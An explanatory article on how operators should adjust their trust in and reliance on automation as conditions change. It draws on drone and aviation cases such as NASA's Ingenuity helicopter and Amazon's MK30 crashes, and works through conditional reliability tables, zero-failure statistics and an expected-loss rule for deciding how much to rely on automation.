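# Adjusting reliance on automation as conditions change

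## What it means for trust to follow conditions

Automation is technology that senses, decides or acts in place of a person, from an autopilot that holds an altitude to an aircraft that plans and flies its whole route. In aviation, an operator usually still supervises it and can check it, overrule it or take over. How much the operator should rely on it depends on how well it works, which can vary greatly from place to place, even on the same day and with the same software. An operator who relies on it equally everywhere will rely on it too much in some conditions and too little in others. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have worked on this problem since at least the 1980s, mostly as a question about trust.

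A drone that navigates by camera works out its movement by tracking how features on the ground, such as stones, edges and clumps of grass, shift from one picture to the next. It usually combines this with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The method works well over gravel or scrub, but fresh snow and smooth sand have almost no features to track. The drone then has to rely on the inertial sensors alone, adding each small measured movement to the last, so errors accumulate. According to *Not Losing Your Way* (2026), a paper on inspection drones in places such as tunnels and tanks, this fallback cannot guarantee a reliable position if the camera goes without usable features for long. Sony's *Flight environment*, a page of the help guide for its drone, tells pilots not to fly low over water, ice or snow, and adds that vision positioning may not work properly where nothing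 nearby has a clear surface pattern.

NASA probably lost its small Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, because it flew over terrain its navigation system wasn't designed for. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) designed the system for flat, pebbly ground. They planned up to five flights, and Ingenuity made 72. By the last one, on 18 January 2024, it had reached an area of steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) gives the sequence of events. The helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and started down after 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds the navigation system could no longer find enough features. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground. It had landed with a high sideways speed, most likely tipped on the slope, and snapped its rotor blades. Håvard Grip, its first pilot, called the lack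 of texture the most likely of several explanations that fit the data, and SpaceNews reported his view that steep slopes may have contributed. On this account, the camera and software that had worked over pebbles could fail over sand without any part breaking first.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

The most widely used definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the operator then does, whether that is leaving the task to the automation, watching it, checking its output, or taking over. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance comes in degrees, though they often simplify it to all or nothing.

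A model borrowed from social psychology separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. In this model, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. A pilot may trust the autopilot completely and still fly a short manoeuvre by hand, because setting up the autopilot would take longer than the manoeuvre. Another may distrust it but leave it engaged, because three other tasks need attention. A supervisor who looks only at the flight log will misjudge how much each pilot trusts the autopilot. For the same reason, a training course can correct what operators believe about a system without changing their behaviour.

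The standard terms for the two ways reliance can go wrong, misuse and disuse, come from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance, which can show up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, and they attribute much of it to false alarms. Lee and See describe a case of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

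Lee and See add to the definition of misuse by describing it as inadvertently violating the assumptions on which the automation depends. For the camera drone, one such assumption is that the ground has texture. Whether an act of reliance counts as misuse therefore depends on the conditions. Leaving the drone to fly itself is sensible over gravel but may be misuse a minute later over sand.

### Four ways in which trust can fit or fail to fit

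If misuse and disuse are the errors, neither more trust nor less can be the general remedy. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, which they describe with four terms.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability is overtrust, which tends to lead to misuse, while trust that falls short of it is distrust, which tends to lead to disuse. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust in automated vehicles* that the same person's trust may be well calibrated for some situations and badly for others. People often overlook this variation and treat calibration as something an operator either has or lacks.

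Resolution is how finely trust separates levels of capability. With poor resolution, a large drop in what the automation can do produces only a small drop in trust. For example, an operator may trust the drone only slightly less over snow, even though it has gone from very good to barely usable.

Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or mode rather than to the whole machine. Sony's guidance shows why a single level of trust per drone is too crude. Indoors, interference may impair the compass and satellite positioning, while over water the vision system's reliability is in doubt. CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports, considered a case in which a drone had hovered low over water. Its board thought it would have been advisable to switch off the downward-looking vision system at that height. A pilot who does that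 stops relying on one function but continues to use the others.

Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability as they happen. It covers the fall in trust after a failure and the recovery after a run of successes, but Lee and See write that it "also addresses adjustments that should occur when the situation or context changes." An operator whose trust has high temporal specificity lowers it when the drone leaves the gravel and raises it again when the drone returns.

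The wider meaning matters because it allows trust to move before anything goes wrong. Trust that responds only to failures needs a failure to respond to. On Ingenuity's last flight about twelve seconds separated the loss of features from the end of the flight, and at the distance of 100 million miles that Grip mentioned a radio signal takes about nine minutes. Any adjustment had to come before takeoff, from what the team knew about the ground. They did know something about it: four weeks earlier, as NASA JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) records, the helicopter had crossed the widest stretch of sandy, relatively featureless terrain it had ever flown over. (One cannot tell from the crash whether the team trusted the system too much. They may have understood the risk and flown anyway, which is a reasonable thing to do with an aircraft that has already outlived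 its plan many times over.)

Lag can also produce both errors in turn. Lee and See liken poor temporal specificity to a time delay, which makes reliance unstable. Suppose an operator becomes wary only after a bad patch over sand. The drone may be back over gravel by then, so the operator takes over from automation that is working well.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how an operator can be right on average and wrong all the time. The figures are hypothetical. A camera drone makes 80% of its flights over textured ground, where its navigation is right 98% of the time, and 20% over featureless ground, where it is right 58% of the time. These two percentages are its conditional reliabilities: the probability that it does the task correctly in a stated condition. Its average reliability is

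0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 58% = 78.4% + 11.6% = 90%.

Suppose the operator has learned this average from long experience and expects the drone to be right 90% of the time wherever it flies. (Trust is an attitude and can't be measured directly as a percentage, but an expected success rate is a reasonable proxy here.) The results for 1,000 flights, each counted as right or wrong, are shown below.

| | Textured ground | Featureless ground | All flights |
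|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Navigation right | 784 (98%) | 116 (58%) | 900 (90%) |
| Navigation wrong | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| Operator's trust | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Trust minus reliability | −8 points | +32 points | 0 |

The operator's trust is wrong on every flight, 8 points too low on four flights in five and 32 points too high on the rest. A questionnaire that compared the operator's estimate of how often the drone gets it right with the drone's overall record would still show perfect calibration, but only because the errors cancel under this particular schedule of flights. Resolution is zero, since trust does not change at all between the two surfaces while capability changes by 40 points.

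The harm depends on how much trust the operator requires before leaving the task to the automation, a level known as the trust threshold. An operator who wants 95% will never leave this drone alone, which is disuse on the 800 flights where it would have earned the confidence. One who is content with 85% will always leave it alone, which is misuse on the 200 flights that account for 84 of the 100 failures. Both have exactly the same mistaken trust. (How to set the level of reliance in each condition is a separate problem with its own rule.)

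The average also depends on how often the drone flies in each condition. If winter snow raises the share of featureless flights from 20% to 60%, average reliability falls from 90% to 74%, even though the drone and its reliability in each condition haven't changed.

Two conditions are a simplification, because texture and the quality of navigation both vary by degree. *Perception-Aware Autonomous Exploration in Feature-Limited Environments* (2026) includes six real flights in two indoor layouts. The mean position error was lower in the layout with more trackable features, although navigation was good in both, with reported errors below 1.1 metres throughout. The dividing line may also fall somewhere that people would not expect. In the terrain that *GNSS-Denied Semi Direct Visual Navigation for Autonomous UAVs* (2022) compares, the desert has plenty of texture from cacti and the vegetation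 along dry creeks, whereas over the farmland it is often impossible to extract any features. An operator who expected farmland to be easier for a camera than desert would trust the drone more where it has fewer features to track.

### What can change: the environment, the system and the mission

Terrain is one of several conditions that can change. Sorting the others by where the change occurs is useful because the operator has to look in a different place for each kind.

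Changes in the environment include changes in terrain, weather, light and radio interference. Many of these are visible, but the farmland example shows that to recognize the ones that matter, a person also has to know what the sensor needs.

Changes in the system itself, such as a dirty lens, a drifting sensor or new software, are harder to see from outside. Lee and See name a history of poor maintenance, along with weather, as a reason why automation may no longer warrant the reliance it once did. They also separate acute failures, after which the system returns to its earlier capability, from chronic ones such as a software bug, where capability stays lower and trust should too. If a software update alters the way the drone picks out features, the 98% and the 58% both describe the old version, and somebody has to measure them again. Changes in the system and in its surroundings can also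 compound each other. A smudge on the lens may matter little over gravel, where there are thousands of features to spare, but a great deal over thin grass.

How losing a radio link affects a drone's reliability depends on what the link carried. If it carried data that the drone needs for navigation, the drone becomes less reliable. If it carried only the operator's commands and the video, the drone may fly as well as before, but the operator can no longer check it or take over.

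That second possibility has something in common with changes in the mission, meaning changes in the task, the phase of flight, the stakes, or the time available to recover from an error. Changes in the environment and in the system mainly alter how often the automation is right. A change of mission can alter how much reliance is warranted even when that frequency stays the same. Over gravel, the drone in the example goes wrong on 2 flights in 100, whether it is above an empty field or a crowd. An operator who leaves it alone over the field and keeps both hands on the controls over the crowd trusts it equally in both places but relies on it less over the crowd. Both the trust and the reliance are correct, because the trust threshold rises with the risk.

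Phase of flight works in a similar way. JPL required Ingenuity's navigation system to estimate velocity accurately enough for the helicopter to land within narrow limits on vertical and sideways speed. An error in sideways speed that would be harmless in a hover at 12 metres can break the helicopter when it lands. This can fairly be called a change in reliability, because an estimate must meet a stricter standard to count as right. A reliability figure depends on a standard of success, so somebody has to recalculate it when the task tightens that standard. The stakes are a clearer example of a condition separate from reliability, because they can rise while the standard stays the same.

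Operators usually have reason to supervise automation more closely when they have less time to recover. But when they have too little time to act, they can't rely on taking over, and Lee and See accept that automation should have final authority over some time-critical decisions. Operators then have to choose beforehand whether to enter the situation.

### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

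In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir distinguished three kinds of trust by where they come from, and Walker and colleagues explain the distinction for automated cars. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It is fairly stable and exists before any contact with the system. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about this particular system, at first from manuals, news and other people, and later from using it. Situational trust is specific to one situation at one time, and depends on factors such as the weather, the light, how the system behaves there, and the operator's own state.

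Situational trust is the layer that should change when the drone crosses from gravel to sand. Walker and colleagues complain, though, that the model doesn't clearly separate situational from learned trust, and that researchers use the terms interchangeably. The complaint has some force here, because an operator who grows careful over sand is very probably using something learned about sand. In practice, the useful question is whether the operator has learned about each condition separately or lumped them together, as the operator with 90% everywhere did. Walker and colleagues therefore want to measure experience by the number of different situations a person has met, as well as by hours or distance. By that measure, a pilot with 500 flights over gravel is still a beginner over snow.

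Operators can develop some learned trust without flying. Jin, Xiao and Hyde (2026), in *Remotely seeing is believing*, showed about 80 people videos of autonomous vehicles and other systems performing well or badly, and found that watching was enough to change the viewers' trust. A new operator who has seen a few clips of a drone at work may therefore start with a level of trust that fits the terrain in those clips.

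A change in situational trust also does not prove that trust is following the automation's capability. Lee and See cite a study of a car navigation aid in which the system's errors reduced trust more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The drivers in the familiar city had more confidence in themselves.

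## Finding out how reliability changes with terrain, weather, sensors and task

Operators can match their trust to the automation's capability only if somebody has found out what it can do in each condition. A table of conditional reliability is a practical way to record this. Each row names one function and one set of conditions, and gives the evidence for how often the function works there. The operating envelope is the set of conditions for which there is strong enough evidence that the automation works. It may also work outside the envelope, but nobody has shown that yet.

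### Building the table

The first step is to list the aircraft's functions, because they fail for different reasons. A delivery drone has to hold its position, measure its height, avoid obstacles, find a clear spot to land and recognize that it has landed. A single reliability figure for the whole drone would mix these together. Each function also needs a standard of success, such as measuring height to within half a metre.

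The next step is to list the conditions that affect each function. A good way to find them is to ask what the function needs and what could take it away. Camera navigation needs light and a textured surface. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, supplies its own light but needs fairly clear air and a surface that reflects. Amazon's article on testing its MK30 delivery drone lists two kinds of hazard besides environmental ones: faults in the drone's own hardware or software, and mistakes by operators.

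How difficult a condition is depends on the machine. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tele-Traversability* that whether a ground robot can cross a patch of terrain depends on both the terrain and the robot. The same holds for aircraft, so a table of one drone's reliability in different conditions doesn't carry over to a drone with a different camera.

Reliability can also depend on how long the automation has to process its sensor data, a condition that is easy to miss because it has nothing to do with terrain or weather. Costello and Xu's *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification* describes a US Marine Corps demonstration in which a helicopter flew resupply missions using its own sensors. The safety pilot had to take over at least twice because the helicopter was getting too close to trees. The test team then added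 a delay before the helicopter started moving, which gave its processors longer to work on the sensor data, and saw no further problems with its choice of path.

Testers have to compromise on how finely they divide conditions into cells. Five functions, four surfaces, three levels of light, three kinds of weather and three phases of flight make 540 cells, and no test programme will fill them all. Many can be left out because no plausible mechanism connects the condition to the function. Darkness doesn't impair a lidar, for instance. The divisions should be finest where a small change in conditions could greatly change reliability, or where a failure would do the most harm.

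Evidence for the cells comes from tests, simulation and service records. Testers can create rare conditions on purpose, which gives them evidence that ordinary flying might take years to produce. For example, Amazon's engineers use software to stop one of the drone's motors or disable its main flight computer just after launch, in forward flight and at the moment of delivery.

Simulation can cover still more combinations of conditions, but only conditions it includes. Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*, tested a task in which one small drone spots a person and sends the coordinates to another. The task worked repeatedly when the team connected the real onboard computers to a simulated aircraft. On a farm in Michigan, message delays differed from those in the simulation, some messages never arrived,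 and the team had to change the code.

Service records come from real use, but they mostly cover the conditions in which people choose to fly. For example, if a pilot cancels every flight in snow, that pilot's records will contain no failures in snow.

Cells with no evidence should be marked "no evidence". If someone fills them with the overall average or a neighbouring cell's figure, later readers can't tell that guess from a measurement.

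### What a record without failures proves

Suppose a drone has made 50 flights over snow without a failure. That sounds good, but a drone with a fairly high failure rate could do the same by luck. If the true failure rate is *p* and each flight is independent of the others, the chance of *n* flights in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

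(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 5.8%.

Fifty flights without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/*n* for *n* flights with no failures, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean flights, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. The rule overstates the limit when there are very few flights. For five clean flights, the number NASA originally planned for Ingenuity, it gives 60%, while the exact limit is 45%. One failure in 50 flights raises the limit from about 6% to about 9%.

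The table below shows part of a conditional reliability table for a hypothetical drone. The last column gives the 95% upper limit for each cell.

| Function | Condition | Flights | Failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position by camera | Gravel, daylight | 600 | 12 | 3.2% |
| Position by camera | Fresh snow, daylight | 10 | 0 | 26% |
| Position by camera | Fresh snow, dusk | 0 | – | No evidence |
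| Height by lidar | Dry air | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Height by lidar | Rain, previous software | 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| Height by lidar | Rain, current software | 0 | – | No evidence |

Of the three camera rows, only the gravel row supports a confident statement about the failure rate, which is probably around 2% and very unlikely to be above 3.2%. The camera has failed 12 times over gravel and never over snow, but the last column shows why these counts alone are not enough to conclude that it works better over snow.

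The calculation also assumes that the flights are independent, and they often aren't. Fifty flights on one dry afternoon, with one pilot and one aircraft at one site, are closer to one test than to fifty because they share the same conditions. It therefore also helps to record how many different days, sites and aircraft each cell includes.

Few organisations can make 3,000 flights in every combination of conditions, so they also have to infer reliability from how a function works and what would make it fail.

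### Terrain under the camera

A reliability table for Ingenuity's camera navigation would have started with one well-supported row, for flat, pebbly ground. NASA JPL says the system's limited ability to track features was more than enough there for the first five flights.

The helicopter showed signs of trouble over smooth sand before it crashed. According to NASA, its navigation system had difficulty tracking the smooth terrain on Flight 70, and it landed roughly. Two flights later, a short vertical hop ended the mission. By the rule of three, 71 flights without losing the aircraft put the loss rate below about 4%, but this applies to the mixture of terrain it had crossed up to then. A separate row for sand would have contained very few flights, including one with a rough landing.

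The same camera navigation had also failed for a reason unrelated to terrain. NASA explains that about 54 seconds into Flight 6, the system lost a single image, and every later image had the wrong timestamp. The software then kept correcting the helicopter's estimated motion for errors that didn't exist. Sorting failures only by terrain would have hidden this cause.

Ingenuity survived Flight 6 partly because it stopped using its camera navigation just before landing, so the bad timestamps did no harm in the last moments. IEEE Spectrum reports that JPL had programmed it to do this because dust from the rotors might obscure the images. This precaution isn't enough if the estimated velocity is already badly wrong by then, as it probably was on the last flight. In the table, "camera navigation, final metres" would have its own row, recording how long the helicopter can fly safely without the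 camera.

### Errors in the stored terrain

A drone may also carry a map of the ground. If the map is wrong, the drone can fly into a hill even if every sensor is working perfectly. Russell Bernal and colleagues built such a map from satellite images and US Geological Survey elevation data with resolutions of 1 to 10 metres. They treat gaps in the terrain data as a source of uncertainty separate from errors in satellite positioning and in the measured angle of the drone or its camera.

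A ridge that falls between two data points may be missing from the map, so the drone could plan a path dangerously close to it. Where the map smooths over a gully, the drone flies too high above the ground, and its camera may be too far away to recognize its target. The elevation data also describe only bare earth, so information about trees and buildings has to come from the satellite images.

Map errors need their own rows because they behave differently from sensor faults. An error in a shared map affects every drone that uses it, at the same place each time, while a dirty lens affects one drone until someone cleans it. A second altimeter won't reveal the map error if both altimeters measure height above sea level, but measuring the distance to the ground directly might.

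Two accidents in October 2025 may illustrate this pattern. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, an MK30 struck the boom of a construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and a second MK30 struck the same crane while its operator was looking into the first collision. Amazon says that it models the operating area before a flight and plans paths around known obstacles. The preliminary findings that FLYING summarises don't establish whether the crane was missing from that model. But a missing obstacle would endanger one drone after another, whereas independent sensor faults would rarely cause two collisions at the same spot within minutes.

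In flight it can be hard to tell a map error from a sensor error, because both show up as a disagreement about height. One of Russell Bernal and colleagues' drones sat on the ground at a flat site that the map put at 274 to 275 metres above sea level. It reported about 280 metres in one test, and 270 and then 272 in another test the same day. The ground hadn't moved, so the drone's altitude readings must have been wrong at least part of the time. Altitude errors also affected how the drone located people. When its altitude reading was too low, it calculated that a person in its camera picture was closer than they really were.

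### Height sensing, rain and a software update

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone takes off, flies and lands autonomously. On 16 December 2024, two crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a republished Bloomberg story, reports that the first drone had dropped its package and started its landing sequence when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet. Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet. Faulty lidar readings had led the software to register a landing while the drones were still in the air.

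"Recognize that the drone has landed" deserves a separate row from "measure height", even though both may use the same sensor, because the same error can have very different consequences. An error that would make the drone fly a little too high when it is measuring height would destroy it if it caused the drone to cut its power, as it should on the ground, while still at 200 feet.

The accounts disagree about the weather. Bloomberg, which had seen documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reported light rain and a software update that made the lidar more easily confused by it. FLYING reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's record of one of the crashes, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent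 software update. It doesn't mention rain. (It lists the weather as suitable for visual flight, but this is a matter of visibility and distance from cloud, so it doesn't rule out a light shower.)

The software update is to blame in all three accounts. The safest entry in the table is therefore a failure of landing detection under the new software, with the effect of rain left open until someone has tested that software in both wet and dry conditions. Entering the crashes only under "rain" would be a serious mistake, because operators would keep relying on the drone in dry weather, which is when it failed if FLYING is right.

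Whether an older design would have coped is also disputed. The previous model, the MK27, had lidar and two metal switches on its underside that were pushed in when it touched the ground. A person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the drone registered a landing only when two of these three sensors agreed. Rain can cause false lidar readings but is unlikely to press a switch. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. Its spokesperson called the reporting misleading and said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and the MK30 is safer than earlier drones. She also said Amazon now uses multiple sensor inputs so that a single bad lidar reading cannot cause an accident, but declined to describe how this works.

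Anyone filling in this row for a similar aircraft should therefore find out which sensors have to agree and whether one condition could mislead them all at once. Agreement between two lidars in the same rain is much weaker evidence than agreement between a lidar and a switch, because the rain could mislead both lidars.

### Interference with satellite navigation

Signals from GPS and similar satellite systems are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft. Jamming overwhelms them with radio noise, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, so the receiver may report a wrong position or time that looks normal. The two need separate rows because jamming is usually obvious, while spoofing may go unnoticed.

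A fault in one function can affect another, as when a satellite navigation fault disrupts terrain warnings. The first ground-proximity warning systems, compulsory on US commercial aircraft from 1974, relied on a radar altimeter. *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025) explains that these systems could detect only terrain directly beneath the aircraft, so a crew heading for rising ground might not hear a warning in time. Enhanced systems, introduced in the 1990s, can look ahead because they compare the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map. That position normally comes from satellite navigation.

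The improvement made the system more reliable under one set of conditions in the table but less reliable under another. If spoofing moves the aircraft's reported position to a mountain range, the system can order the crew to climb when they are over the sea. If it instead moves the position away from mountains, the system may give no warning of a real one ahead. Both errors can happen even when the map is accurate and the warning software is working properly.

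The effects can also last longer than the interference. A receiver may keep a false position or time after the aircraft has left the area, and other systems that took corrections from it may still have the error too. A column headed "interference present: yes or no" would therefore misclassify part of the flight. It is more useful to record whether there has been any interference since the last independent position check.

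Satellite navigation can also give wrong positions without any hostile signal. On one set of flights beside a small gully, Russell Bernal and colleagues recorded values indicating that the satellites were poorly placed for an accurate fix. The drone consistently flew to the left of its intended path and once almost hit the trees. Its calculated positions for a detected person were more than 10 metres out. In earlier tests, with the drone's camera pointed at a fixed location, the average horizontal error was about 1.5 metres and the largest about 4.2 metres.

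### How far sensors can degrade before decisions become unsound

In most of these cases, a function stopped working more or less suddenly. Often, though, a sensor gets worse without failing, and somebody has to decide how much worse is acceptable. Costello and Xu tried to find that limit in a simulation.

The imaginary drone circles over hostile territory, gathering information for troops below. It can't defend itself, so it must withdraw temporarily when an enemy aircraft comes within 20 nautical miles and leave for good at 10. The drone could be lost if it leaves too late, but leaving too early abandons the troops. Qualified pilots currently make this judgement.

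The drone has two sensors, an infrared tracker and a radar, and its software combines their measurements to estimate an enemy aircraft's position. Each sensor measures direction, elevation and range. Costello and Xu added random errors to all six measurements and set the typical size of each error (its standard deviation) to 3, 5 or 7, in degrees for the angles and nautical miles for the ranges. They ran all 3⁶ = 729 combinations. In each run, the enemy aircraft started 60 nautical miles away and flew straight at the drone at 300 knots. They recorded how far the estimated position was from the true one when the aircraft was 20 and 10 nautical miles away.

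They then fitted an equation to the results. At 20 nautical miles the predicted error in metres is roughly

−528 + 57*a* + 54*b* + 5*c* + 55*d* + 61*e* − 10*f*,

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the infrared tracker's errors in direction, elevation and range, and *d*, *e* and *f* are the radar's. Each extra degree of angular error adds 54 to 61 metres, while errors in range barely matter. The equation explains about 82% of the variation at both distances. It holds only for errors between 3 and 7. With perfect sensors it would predict an error of minus 528 metres, which is impossible.

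Costello and Xu set the limits for acceptable error at 800 metres at 20 nautical miles and 400 metres at 10, drawing on the opinion of four senior naval officers with extensive experience of such decisions. Because the equation's predictions are imperfect, they lowered the limits for predicted error to 727 and 363 metres, which leaves a margin of about 10%.

The same sensors can be accurate enough for one task but not another. If all six errors are set at 5, the equations predict an error of 582 metres at 20 nautical miles, which is acceptable for deciding when to withdraw, and 443 metres at 10 nautical miles, which is too large for deciding when to leave for good. If all six errors are raised together, the predicted error crosses the first limit when they reach about 5.7 and the second at about 4.5. These values mark the edge of the drone's operating envelope for the two decisions.

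Costello and Xu checked the equations on 25 further runs with randomly chosen error levels. The predictions were wrong by 6% on average at 20 nautical miles and 9% at 10. One was wrong by 30%, more than the 10% margin, but it erred on the safe side by predicting 419 metres when the real error was 322. In these runs, the equations never cleared the drone to decide when its error was above the officers' limit. But they were cautious, and at 10 nautical miles the equation rejected 17 runs, 7 of which were good enough.

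The numbers should be treated with caution. Every run used the same sequence of random draws, scaled up or down, so the 25 checks were easier than they look. Costello and Xu recommend repeating the work with fresh draws each time. The limits also rest on four people's opinions about one scenario. The method is more useful than the figures because it replaces a vague condition such as "degraded radar" with a measured quantity and a stated limit. Monitors that detect degradation in operation need such a limit to compare their readings with.

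### Where the table goes wrong

Conditions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Ingenuity's last landing, for example, probably combined missing terrain texture with a steep slope. A table that listed texture and slope in separate rows might have shown only two moderate problems.

The AAIB, the UK's air accident investigator, attributed the crash of a Phoenix Wings Orca drone to an even less obvious combination of a software bug and a hand controller on the wrong setting. The safety pilot's controller was still on "disarm" when the drone took off on its sixth flight in a row. When the drone later came within range of the controller, its motors lost power, its emergency parachute system shut down, and it fell from 60 metres. Tests might have missed the problem if the controller had been on the right setting or out of range.

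Ten conditions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so testing every combination is impractical. The most important combinations to test are those in which one condition removes the protection against another, as happened when the Orca's controller disabled the parachute as well as the motors. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes how Amazon deliberately tested one combination. In February 2025, staff at Pendleton put a cart in the delivery area beneath a hovering MK30, and another employee flew a second drone above it. The test ended in a collision and substantial damage, but it took place on a closed range and nobody was hurt.

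Simulation can cover more combinations than flight tests can, provided analysts look for them. Costello and Xu's equation adds up the effects of the six errors, so it would not capture a case in which two bad measurements together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

Another common mistake is to use categories so broad that they hide how few tests were done in some conditions. Suppose a drone has made 300 flights in rain without a failure. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. But if 290 of those flights were in drizzle and 10 in heavy rain, the upper limit for heavy rain alone is 26%.

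"Obstacles" is a similarly coarse category. Amazon's tests included putting up a crane and flying a helicopter in the drone's path, and its route planning avoids known buildings, bridges and power lines. FLYING reports that in November 2025 an MK30 clipped an internet cable while taking off from a customer's backyard in Waco, Texas. A helicopter and a thin cable are very different targets for a sensor, so success with one is weak evidence about the other. The table should also record near misses and rough landings, because they often show where to split a row before an accident does.

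Evidence can also go out of date, so every row needs to list the software version and the hardware fitted at the time. When either changes, the rows for the affected functions return to "no evidence" until someone repeats the tests. Retesting functions that a change clearly doesn't touch would be wasteful, but engineers don't always know which functions those are, and the NTSB found that a software update was enough to bring down Amazon's drones. A fixed set of test flights after every update, covering the weak cells as well as the easy ones, takes much less work than rebuilding the whole table.

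Finally, the test site may differ from the place where people will use the automation. When Amazon began drone deliveries near Phoenix, Arizona, it expected more dust than elsewhere and believed it had designed for it. But it found there that dust could sometimes interfere with an altitude sensor and, in extremely rare cases, could have given the drone a wrong height. Amazon says this never caused a safety issue, but it paused flights across the whole fleet to make changes.

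By then, the company had reported 5,166 test flights totalling 1,300 hours. Some had not gone perfectly, but even if all of them had, they would have put an upper limit of about 0.06% on the failure rate, and that limit would have applied only to the mix of conditions at the test sites. If just 10 of the flights had been in heavy dust, the upper limit for heavy dust would still have been 26%.

Russell Bernal and colleagues are careful about this in their own work. They flew two drones of the same model over farmland with a small gully, and tested on a steeper hill from the ground because they had no permission to fly there. They simulated flights in the Rocky Mountains but made no real ones there. They know that the software for picking out water in satellite images tends to mistake shaded mountainsides for lakes, but the accurate entry in their table for real mountain flights would be "no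 evidence".

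## Deciding how much to rely on the automation in each condition

How much an operator should rely on the automation in each condition depends on how reliable it is there, how serious a failure would be, and how well the operator could prevent the failure or do the job by hand. A table of conditional reliability covers only the first of these. A reliability of 98% may be enough to leave a survey drone alone over an empty field, but an airliner that got 2% of its landings wrong would be unusable.

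*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, starts from the idea that a rational operator relies on an automated aid when doing so brings the largest gains or the smallest losses. Any other choice is misuse or disuse. So the automation's reliability alone isn't enough to judge whether someone relied on it too much.

### The expected-loss rule

For a task that either succeeds or fails, the expected loss is the probability of failure multiplied by the loss from a failure, *L*. *L* can be measured in money or arbitrary points, as long as every other loss is in the same unit.

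The automation fails with probability *q*, which is one minus its conditional reliability. An operator who watches it catches each failure in time to prevent the loss with probability *d*, so only a share 1 − *d* of failures does harm. Watching takes effort worth *k*, mostly attention taken from other work. An operator who does the task by hand fails with probability *h* and spends effort worth *e*.

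| Option | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Full reliance: leave the automation alone | *qL* |
| Supervised reliance: watch it and step in if needed | *q*(1 − *d*)*L* + *k* |
| Manual control | *hL* + *e* |

The operator should choose the option with the smallest total. Watching is worthwhile when it prevents more loss than it costs, which means when *qdL* is greater than *k*. It follows that leaving the automation unwatched makes sense only if its reliability is at least

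1 − *k*/(*dL*).

This is the trust threshold for choosing full over supervised reliance, and it rises with *L*. If the operator has no chance of catching a failure, *d* is zero and supervising is pointless, so the choice is between full reliance and manual control.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a fuller criterion of the same kind for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It requires the probability of misses and false alarms for both, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit from right ones, and how often failures occur. The simpler rule in the table ignores false alarms, which matter a great deal for detectors and takeovers.

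Watching the automation is more of a burden at some points in a flight than at others. Dzindolet and colleagues expect the burden of attending to a task to grow with the number of other tasks, fatigue and boredom. They cite an experiment in which people relied too much on an automated monitor only when they had two other tasks to do by hand. Some of that extra reliance may be reasonable, because watching the automation takes a busy operator away from more work. It becomes misuse when the harm from additional failures outweighs the benefit of the attention saved.

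### Comparing the automation with the person who would replace it

Suppose an automated system completes a task 98% of the time in clear air and a pilot completes it 99% of the time. If the losses from failure are equal and effort is too small to matter, the pilot should fly by hand. In fog, the automation drops to 85%, but the pilot, who can't see much, drops to 60%. The pilot should then rely on the automation more, even though it is over seven times as likely to fail as in clear air, because flying by hand would fail 40% of the time and the automation would fail 15% of the time.

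In fog, a pilot should therefore trust the automation less but rely on it more. A pilot with well-calibrated trust expects the automation to perform worse in these conditions and still hands over the task.

Supervision may also be less useful in fog, because a pilot who could otherwise catch most errors by looking out of the window has to depend on instruments, some of which may share the automation's fault. Fifteen failures in 100 may be unacceptable whoever is flying. The rule selects only the best of the listed options, so the list should include delaying the flight or landing somewhere else, along with the drawbacks of each.

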